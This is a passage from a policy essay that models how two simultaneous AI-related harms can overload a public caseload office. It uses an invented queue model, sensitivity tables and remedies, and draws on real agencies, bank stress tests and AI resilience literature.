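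With either stressor alone, the office receives 95 cases a month and has no backlog, so a risk register that added the two backlogs would show none. With both stressors, the office receives 110 cases a month, 10 more than it can close. The register would have shown the problem if it had added the workloads and compared the total with the office's capacity.

### If capacity stays fixed

Suppose first that the office can always close 100 cases a month. If both stressors last for six months, the backlog grows by 10 cases a month and reaches 60, at which point a new case waits about 18 days. Arrivals then return to 80 a month, so the office clears 20 old cases a month and has no backlog three months later.

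### If overload drives staff away

Now suppose that some staff leave when the backlog is large. Let *Aₜ* be the cases that arrive in month *t*, *Cₜ* the number the office can close that month, and *Bₜ* the backlog at the end of it. Then

*Bₜ* = *Bₜ₋₁* + *Aₜ* − *Cₜ*, but never below 0

*Cₜ₊₁* = *Cₜ* + 2 − 0.1*Bₜ*, but never above 100.

The 2 stands for recruitment. The 0.1 means that for every ten cases waiting at the end of a month, the office loses enough staff to close one fewer case each month. The ceiling of 100 represents a fixed budget. The table compares overlaps of five and six months.

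| Month | Backlog, fixed capacity, six-month overlap | Capacity, five-month overlap | Backlog, five-month overlap | Capacity, six-month overlap | Backlog, six-month overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 99.0 | 41.0 | 99.0 | 41.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 96.9 | 54.1 | 96.9 | 54.1 |
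| 6 | 60 | 93.5 | 40.6 | 93.5 | 70.6 |
| 7 | 40 | 91.4 | 29.2 | 88.4 | 62.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 90.5 | 18.7 | 84.2 | 58.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 90.6 | 8.0 | 80.4 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 91.8 | 0 | 76.7 | 60.9 |
| 11 | 0 | 93.8 | 0 | 72.6 | 68.3 |
| 12 | 0 | 95.8 | 0 | 67.7 | 80.6 |

After a five-month overlap, the office clears its backlog by month 10. After a six-month overlap, the backlog falls to about 58 cases in month 9 and then grows without limit, although the shock ended three months earlier. In month 18 the formula would make capacity negative, so capacity needs a floor of zero. From then on the office closes no cases and the backlog grows by 80 a month.

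This happens because recruitment makes up for departures only when the backlog is 20 or less. In months 7 to 9 the office still closes more cases than it receives, but it loses staff faster than it replaces them. In month 10 its capacity drops below 80, the normal number of arrivals. The loop resembles the one in Rudolph and Repenning's model, except that overwhelmed staff here leave rather than slow down.

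The two equations also give a dividing line. Once arrivals are back at 80, the office recovers only if

*Bₜ* < 20 + 3.7(*Cₜ₊₁* − 80).

An office with a backlog of exactly 20 and a capacity of 80 would stay at those values. The slope of 3.7 is the positive solution of *s*(*s* − 1) = 10, where 10 is 1 divided by the staff-loss figure. An office exactly on the line with this slope stays on it from month to month.

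At the end of month 5, the backlog is 54 and the line is at 70, so the office can still recover. A month later the backlog is 71 and the line has dropped to 51. By the end of month 9 the backlog has shrunk to 58, but the line is at 8. A manager who watched only the backlog would see three months of improvement while recovery became harder. Before the shock the office could handle 100 arrivals a month, but by month 10 arrivals would have to fall to 66 a month for it to recover, which is an example of hysteresis.

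The five-month scenario avoids collapse, but 12 extra cases in month 5 would cause it. If cases arrive independently at an average of 110 a month, the monthly number typically varies by about 10, so 12 extra would not be unusual.

### How much depends on the staff-loss figure

A small change in the staff-loss figure can decide whether the office survives.

| Staff-loss figure | Backlog clears after a five-month overlap | Backlog clears after a six-month overlap |
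|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Month 9 | Month 13 |
| 0.09 | Month 9 | Never |
| 0.10 | Month 10 | Never |
| 0.11 | Month 13 | Never |
| 0.12 | Never | Never |

For the six-month overlap, the outcome changes at about 0.087. An analyst could hardly measure the figure that precisely in one office. If the office has 20 staff who each close five cases a month, overload drives out about three and a half people during the six months at 0.08, and about four and a half at 0.10. The difference is one resignation, and people resign for many other reasons.

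Records from many offices would give a better estimate. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025) covers the US state offices that decide disability claims. From the 2019 to the 2023 fiscal year, these offices lost 11% of their experienced examiners and decided 15% fewer claims. Pending claims almost doubled to 1.12 million, although new claims fell by 5%. So a backlog can grow because capacity falls, even when demand does not rise.

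It is less clear whether the backlog drove the examiners out. The share who left each year rose from 15% in 2019 to 25% in 2022 as pending claims mounted, but fell to 16% in 2024, when pending claims reached a record 1.18 million. Vermont and Rhode Island had the lowest examiner turnover and the shortest average processing times, but departures may cause delays as well as result from them. Vermont's managers credit their low turnover to a career ladder that brought higher pay.

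These figures allow a rough check on the invented staff-loss figure of 0.1. In 2023 the pending claims amounted to about seven months of work, and 20% of examiners left, or about 1.7% a month. An office that closes 100 cases a month would, at those rates, have a backlog of 700 cases and lose capacity for 1.7 cases each month. Even if the backlog caused every departure, the staff-loss figure would be only about 0.0024, roughly a fortieth of the invented one. Capacity would then begin to fall only when the backlog passed about 800 cases, and the office would recover from a six-month overlap as easily as if its capacity were fixed.

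Staff who deal with fraud or break-ins might react faster, because their cases are more urgent than disability claims. But without evidence that they do, the fixed-capacity version is the better starting point.

Staff losses may also depend on the pressure to clear the backlog, not only on its size. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) examined how Britain's Home Office decides asylum claims. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, even though the backlog was shrinking, from 97,787 cases at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, links the departures to the pressure to reduce the backlog, but the Home Office held no detailed exit interviews that could identify the causes. If targets drive people out, the model should make staff loss depend on how hard managers push to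 clear the backlog, and pushing harder could then increase the losses.

However, that office has not collapsed. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Acting Permanent Secretary at the Home Office* (2026) puts staff turnover at 22% in December 2025, the lowest since 2018/19. (The Home Office and the inspector seem to calculate turnover differently.) The number of decision-makers fell from 2,547 to 2,168 in the year to September 2025, yet the office made more initial decisions than in any year since 2002.

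Report Fraud, the real service most like the invented office, has also become faster. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that viable reports now reached a local police force in 5.25 days on average, down from 37.25 a year earlier. He had no data yet on how many the police then investigated.

### Comparing remedies

The next table returns to the six-month overlap with a staff-loss figure of 0.1 and tries several remedies.

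| Remedy | Highest backlog | When the backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Never |
| Capacity of 110 from the start | 0 | No backlog forms |
| Capacity for 10 more cases a month, added in month 7 | 71 | Month 11 |
| The same, added in month 10 | No limit | Never |
| One stressor halved from the start | 15 | Month 7 |
| One stressor halved from month 5 | 55 | Month 14 |
| One stressor halved from month 6 | No limit | Never |

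Timing matters as much as the choice of remedy. In month 7, enough added staff to close 6 extra cases a month would save the office. By month 10, saving it would take enough added staff to close 14 extra cases a month.

A capacity of 110 prevents any backlog because it equals the arrivals, provided the ceiling in the second equation also rises to 110. But if arrivals varied at random, the backlog would still typically be about 15 after six months. The extra capacity would also be expensive, since the office would use only 80 of the 110 in normal months. And it would move the tipping point without removing it, as Rudolph and Repenning found when they considered adding people in their model. If each stressor brought 20 cases a month instead of 15, a seven-month overlap would destroy the larger office too.

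Halving one stressor from the start leaves 102.5 arrivals a month. The backlog then never passes 20 during the six months, so capacity stays at 100. This works only because the overlap ends; if both stressors continued indefinitely, the backlog would pass 20 in month 9 and staff losses would begin to outpace recruitment. The office would then need a capacity of at least 102.5, or a reduction in the other stressor too.

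The extra capacity could come from AI instead of staff, but only if AI helped the office close more cases. In the inspectors' survey, 137 asylum decision-makers gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive, and 55 agreed while 38 disagreed. Such a survey does not measure how many more cases they closed, which is the figure needed for the model.

### What the model leaves out

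The model treats emergency recruits as fully productive from their first month. In the American disability offices, new examiners usually train for a year, and experienced staff often have to stop or reduce their own casework to teach them. An office generally takes about two years to close more cases as a result. People hired in month 7 would therefore reduce the invented office's capacity just when it was most needed, unless they already knew the work. Hiring in a hurry can also lead to worse decisions. The Home Office recruited more than 800 asylum decision-makers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required, and Tuckett names this as one reason for the poor quality of decisions.

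**Triage.** Real offices do not treat all cases alike. An office could deal first with break-ins still under way and leave small frauds until later. This would reduce the harm from a given backlog, but people at the back of the queue would wait longer. Since July 2024 the Home Office has prioritised asylum seekers it houses or supports, and Tuckett notes that this may have left fewer staff for other claims. A better model would keep a separate backlog for each kind of case and weight each by the harm that delay causes.

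Some victims give up, which reduces demand. If a tenth of those waiting dropped out each month, the office would clear its backlog by month 10 even after a six-month overlap, but about 26 victims would have received no help. Selen, Adan and colleagues (2015), in *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems*, found that dropouts keep an overloaded queue from growing indefinitely, although it can still alternate between long periods of light and heavy congestion.

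In their model, congestion arises because cases that wait take longer to handle. They cite a study in which critically ill patients who waited more than six hours for intensive care stayed there a day longer on average. Break-ins could behave the same way, since an intruder with more time can damage more systems.

Victims who hear nothing may report again. Engineers know this problem from computer networks. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. When arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, the queue filled up and was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended. Users whose requests had timed out kept sending them again, so the server could not catch up. Without these retries the queue would have emptied, and cutting new requests to 8 a second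 let the server recover quickly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that retries were the most common cause of persistent overload in an earlier study of 22 real failures of this type at 11 organisations.

The invented office could therefore collapse without losing any staff. Suppose its capacity is fixed at 100, but answering requests for news from every ten waiting victims takes as much time each month as handling one case. The backlog from a six-month overlap then clears in month 12 instead of month 9. If every four waiting victims take up that much time, the backlog never clears. Hiring would help, but a web page where victims can check the progress of their case might be cheaper.

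The model leaves out rework, because it counts every closed case as finished. Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar point out in *When to use speedup* that working faster during congestion can worsen the congestion by creating more rework. The asylum figures fit this. When interviews had no time limit, 2.1% of them needed a further interview. The figure was 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025, after the Home Office had introduced a standard two-hour interview, though the newer staff were also less well trained.

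Work can also move to another institution. The NAO's *four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system* says that many claims refused while the Home Office was clearing its backlog went on to the appeals tribunal. (The NAO is Britain's public spending watchdog.) By March 2025 the tribunal had 73,000 open cases of this kind, almost five times as many as in 2019–20. A model of the first office alone would show that office recovering but leave out the tribunal's new backlog.

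**Adversaries.** Criminals may notice that reports go unread and commit more fraud while the delay lasts. If every ten waiting cases led to one more fraud a month, the backlog would follow the same path as with repeat reports, but each extra report would come from a new victim. Faster replies to existing victims would not prevent these frauds, so an analyst would need to know how many of the extra reports came from people who had already reported the same crime.

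## Testing a coupled model and using it to decide

In the worked model, a difference of about one resignation determines whether the office recovers or collapses. Officials should not base spending on such a model until someone has tested it, but they can still use an untested model to work out where to look for problems.

### Four tests

A model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any past record, so the first test is to predict records that the analyst did not use to set them. With data from 20 fraud offices, the analyst could fit the model to 12 and predict the backlogs of the other eight. The predictions for months in which two harms surged together matter most, because a coupled model is built to predict what happens in those months.

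The model should also predict better than simpler models. In the worked example, adding the backlogs that each stressor causes alone gives a prediction of no backlog after six months. Adding the workloads and comparing them with a fixed capacity gives 60 cases, and the model in which overload drives staff away gives 71. If the real backlog were 62, the staff-loss model would be far more accurate than the first method but less accurate than the second. This would suggest that the two harms compete for staff, but not that overload makes people leave.

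Next, the model's advice has to survive changes in its least certain figures. The predicted collapse fails this test. If recruitment still adds capacity for two cases a month, as in the original equations, the collapse disappears once the staff-loss figure is below about 0.087. Records from American disability offices suggested a figure of about 0.0024 at most. Some of the advice holds up better. Halving one stressor from the start prevents the collapse whether the figure is 0.10 or 0.12, while adding capacity for 10 cases in month 7 works at 0.10 and fails at 0.12. An official who cannot pin the figure down can still prefer the remedy that works at both values. (At 0.0024 the office recovers without either, and the money buys only shorter waits.)

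The last test is to state beforehand what result would refute the model. At a staff-loss figure of 0.1, a six-month overlap should reduce the office's capacity by about 12%. The analyst could declare that a reduction of less than 5% would refute that version of the model. Otherwise, the analyst could easily explain a mild outcome afterwards as a lucky year for recruitment.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it and acted on it. If officials respond to a warning by hiring staff and the office survives, the model may still have been right about what would have happened without the new staff. Kolt and colleagues discuss this problem as "performative prediction", using the example of algorithms whose forecasts of house prices influence those prices. The analyst should therefore forecast what will happen if nobody intervenes, and check that forecast in offices where nobody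 did.

Some models cannot be tested because they contain quantities that nobody knows how to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but treats it as conceptual shorthand because there is no agreed measure of either.

### Why a short history fits several models

Two models with different mechanisms can fit the same record and still give different predictions. Statisticians call this a problem of *identifiability*. The table compares two versions of the invented office during and after a six-month overlap. In one, overload drives staff away, with a staff-loss figure of 0.1. In the other, nobody leaves, but for every 15 waiting victims, answering requests for news takes as much time each month as handling one case.

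| Month | Backlog if staff leave | Backlog if victims ask for news |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| 6 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
| 8 | 58.0 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 80.6 | 0 |

For six months the two offices' backlogs stay within about three cases of each other, while chance alone typically shifts monthly arrivals by about ten. One office clears its backlog in month 11, and the other never does. An official deciding at the end of month 6 whether to pay for emergency staff can't tell from the backlog figures which office will recover.

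Waiting for more months of data would settle the question too late. A staff count or a log of repeat calls would distinguish the two offices sooner. By month 7, departures have cut the first office's capacity to 88 cases a month. The second office still has all its staff, but repeat calls take up some of their time, so it can close about 95.

If a quiet office never had more than 20 cases waiting, even a long record from it contains no information about how staff behave when there are 70. Records from many offices are more useful, provided their staff leave for similar reasons, because some of the offices will have been through an overload.

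### What experts can add

Where records are missing, analysts can ask people with relevant experience, which is known as *expert elicitation*. One conversation with a fraud manager could rule out a coupling, for example if the manager knows that the break-in team never covers for the fraud team. Managers can also estimate quantities, but the questions should be about things they have seen. Many managers who couldn't estimate a staff-loss coefficient could say how many of 20 investigators would probably leave during six months of overload.

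A manager might honestly answer "between two and eight", which is not precise enough when a single resignation can decide the outcome. In that case, the figure needs to be measured.

In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the analyst already knows, and the analyst then gives more weight to the experts who do well. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value in only five cases out of ten is overconfident. The method works for waiting times and staff turnover, but there are hardly any known answers about joint AI crises to test experts on, and experts who are good at estimating waiting times or turnover may not be good at estimating joint crises.

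Modellers can also check an expert's estimates for contradictions. Suppose an expert puts the yearly chance of a fraud surge at 10%, the chance of a break-in surge at 20%, and the chance of a break-in surge in a year with a fraud surge at 50%. The chance of both in the same year is then 5%, so the chance of a fraud surge in a year with a break-in surge must be 25%. If the expert says 60%, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Consistent estimates can also be wrong, and ten experts who have all read the same reports do not give ten independent opinions.

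### Imposing two harms at once

In a stress test, analysts work out what would happen if a given shock occurred, so they do not need to estimate how likely the shock is. Stress tests are therefore suitable for models that have not passed the tests above, and for exercises with no mathematical model.

The most useful pairs of harms to test are those in which one disrupts the response to the other. Center for AI Policy's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* describes a scenario in which someone uses AI-generated emergency calls to overwhelm fire crews. If nine consecutive reports of a burning building are fake, the crew has to decide whether to send a full response to the tenth. A stress test could add such calls during a real flood. Another pair comes from a report by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop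 AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, says the report warns that people use AI tools after terror attacks to spread conspiracy theories and incite violence. Because the attack prompts the second harm, the two will coincide more often than they would by chance.

The organisers should run each harm separately as well as both together, because a joint run alone shows whether the office copes but not whether the harms made each other worse.

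In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues propose running such tests on simulated institutions, with AI agents playing the public. They ask, for example, how many AI-written comments it would take before an institution running a public consultation could no longer pick out the useful ones. Simulations are easy to repeat with either harm alone or both together. But simulated people inherit the biases of the AI models behind them, so the researchers want to calibrate the results against real behaviour. They have not yet carried out the proposal.

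Governments have begun to hold AI exercises with real officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated crisis. The Bank of England has planned something closer to a test of coupling. An exercise in December 2026 will examine how financial authorities coordinate when several incidents involving advanced AI happen at once, and a stress test in 2027 will include an advanced-AI scenario (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). One reason for concern is that AI is tying financial firms together through common technologies and providers (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

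### Working back from failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with a failure and works back to what could cause it. In the invented office, failure means never recovering. If both stressors bring the same number of cases, the office fails when each brings at least 48 a month for one month, 21 for three months, 15 for six or 12 for twelve. An official can then judge which of these looks most plausible. These numbers still assume a staff-loss figure of 0.1, but the method also works without equations. The official can ask staff what would have to happen for their office to stop functioning.

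European bank supervisors ran a large exercise of this kind in 2026, described in ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. It concerned geopolitical shocks rather than AI, although cyberattacks were among the banks' most common choices of trigger. Each of 110 banks had to devise a scenario that would lower its capital ratio (its best-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) by at least three percentage points. The supervisors chose that figure because banking sectors that lost capital over the previous 15 to 20 years typically lost 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year. Banks could combine up to five trigger events but could not assume any new government support. They also had to explain how the scenario would affect their access to cash and what they would do about it.

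Most banks traced the path from events to losses sensibly. The problems were mainly in the connections. Many banks planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if they all take them at once. Many also modelled poorly how a loss of capital and a shortage of cash affect each other. Some expected to keep expanding their business during the crisis. Some needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target, which could mean either that they were safer or that their models were barely sensitive to shocks.

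An official could look for the same fault in emergency plans without any model. If five police forces each plan to hire 10 of the same 20 computer-forensics contractors in a crisis, at most two can carry out their plans at the same time. IAPS's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends an inventory of the AI security experts in each US agency, because existing ways of bringing in outsiders are too slow for a crisis. The inventory should also record which outside experts appear in more than one agency's plans.

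Pielichata (2026), in *Crisis?*, reports that when banks chose their own scenarios, some concentrated mainly on tariffs, and only about a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. These choices were not necessarily mistakes, because the supervisors had asked for the scenario that mattered most to each bank, not the most likely one. But participants who choose their own scenario may also prefer one they already know how to model. One remedy would be to have each bank design one scenario and receive another from outside.

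### Capacity, hazards or time

Officials who account for coupling can build general capacity to respond, reduce a particular hazard, or slow the arrival of new hazards. Each policy depends on different assumptions.

| Policy | Example | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build general capacity | Train investigators to handle both fraud and break-ins | Staff can switch between harms, and most harm is reversible | The surge comes before the training is finished |
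| Reduce one hazard | Block scam calls | Officials know which hazard matters most | Criminals change methods |
| Slow new hazards | Delay the release of an AI model | The delay holds everywhere, and offices use the time | Another developer releases a similar model |

In the invented office, neither stressor causes a backlog on its own, so delaying the second until the first has passed would prevent the overload. If both are permanent, a delay only postpones the overload, unless the office adds capacity in the meantime.

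In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Since nobody can foresee which harms will follow, they favour measures that limit the damage in many possible futures. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, which they consider hard to enforce and likely to create single points of failure. Microsoft's monthly software fixes rose about eightfold in a year, which counts somewhat against their expectation of gradual change. An office that adopts AI slowly can still suddenly receive far more work from people who adopted it quickly. But such surges also strengthen the case for resilience, because they make spare capacity more valuable.

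In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about speed. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. Controlling what developers build becomes harder as more developers are able to build it, and such controls block good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation alongside these controls.

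One objection to all three policies is that societies adapt on their own, as they did to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI may give societies years instead of decades to adapt, and may weaken the institutions that have to adapt. Evidence from the tribunals described earlier supports both sides, since the New South Wales tribunal became more punctual under a heavier load while Australia's national tribunal began to miss a target.

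### How much is known about resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Against cyberattacks, these might be strengthening logins, isolating infected systems, restoring data from offline backups and reporting incidents so that others can learn from them. The report also describes how one weak part can delay the recovery of the rest. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

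There is little evidence that such measures work against AI harms. The report's examples come from risks that did not involve AI, and many of the newer measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. It is also unclear which risks are the most likely or serious, especially where AI interacts with hospitals, schools or financial systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise values resilience most where prevention is difficult, but acknowledges that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for.

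The *International AI Safety Report* considers known spending on resilience small compared with investment in AI, which included $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, awarded a total of up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but the comparison is less clear there because technical work on resilience is only one of several causes the money will support.

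Defensive AI may also help attackers, because they can use the same tools to find software flaws. So an official who buys such a tool to relieve a repair team has to consider whether it will also add to the team's work.

### When no buffer would be enough

Spare capacity to respond is no help against a harm that leaves no survivors. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that humanity would get no second attempt. They want an international halt to its development. On this view, prevention has to come first, because funding fraud investigators would not reduce the main danger.

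Whether to buffer against ordinary overloads or try to prevent a catastrophe depends on how likely the catastrophe is, as an invented example shows. Suppose an ordinary overload has a 10% chance of happening each year and does 100 units of harm, and a buffer halves that harm. The buffer then prevents 5 units a year on average. Suppose also that a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm, and a preventive measure that costs the same as the buffer cuts its probability by a tenth. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 a year, the measure prevents 100 units a year on average. If it is 1 in a million, the measure prevents 0.1. The two policies are equally good at 1 in 20,000, but nobody can measure the probability precisely enough to tell which side of that threshold it falls on. People whose estimates fall on different sides will therefore prefer different policies, even if they accept the same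 model of overload.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an argument for extinction also has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt, even though people are spread widely and live in different circumstances. The paper adds that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery. A regulator with no time to inspect AI companies can neither prevent a disaster nor manage one, so some general capacity is worth having on either view. Bales suggests that a disorganised society would be easier for an AI to take over, which supports the same conclusion. But fraud investigators would contribute much less to prevention than inspectors would.

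### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues draw three proposals for governing AI from the study of complex systems. Regulators should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, with automated oversight if necessary, because people cannot check every use of a popular tool. Rules should change as information arrives, which is a reason to prefer broad standards to detailed lists. And regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests of a model's dangerous capabilities.

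Their main argument is that delay can cost far more than early action when harm multiplies. Monthly losses that start at £1 million reach £64 million after six months if they double every month, but only £7 million if they grow by £1 million a month. Likewise, a pandemic lockdown is most effective before the disease has spread, when people know least about it.

Whether the argument for acting early applies to a particular AI harm depends on how the harm grows, which testing a model could help us learn. It would apply to an office close to collapse, but an office that can clear its backlog in four weeks may do better to wait for evidence. Early action also has downsides that can grow, since a rule that delays a useful medical tool may delay everything built on it. Kolt and colleagues leave setting thresholds for specific cases to future work.

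### What slack costs and who should pay

Suppose extra capacity costs £1 million a year and prevents overloads that would cost £15 million each. The capacity pays for itself if an overload would otherwise happen at least once every 15 years. In the earlier example with ten harms, the plausible frequency of overloads ranged from once in 15 years to once in 87. At once in 87 years, the government would spend nearly £6 for every £1 it saved.

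Spare capacity costs less if staff have useful work that can wait, such as training or visits to help firms improve their security. It is still hard to defend politically after a quiet year, and it could reduce the pressure on those who cause the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, and publicly funded investigators would not change that. Making developers legally liable could shift some of the cost back to them.

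Talk of interacting crises can make responsibility harder to assign. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe harms that arise from many separate AI systems, with no single actor mainly responsible. In the simple queue at 85% utilisation, fraud or break-ins alone would lengthen the time a case takes by 3.3 service times, but together they lengthen it by 13.3. Assigning each source only the delay it would cause alone leaves half of the total unassigned. Assigning each the delay it adds once the other is present gives a sum of 20, which is more than the total. Averaging the two amounts gives 6.7 each, which covers the delay exactly, but choosing to average is a decision about fairness, not a result of the model.

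An overloaded agency may also blame interacting crises for its own mistakes, or for cuts that politicians chose to make. Overlapping disasters and deliberate cuts both contributed to FEMA's staff shortage in 2025. An inquiry into an overload should therefore report how many staff the agency had lost before the surge, who decided on the cuts, and how much of the extra work came from each harm. Governments could also put one department in charge of each joint scenario they test, as Britain already does for each risk in its national assessment.
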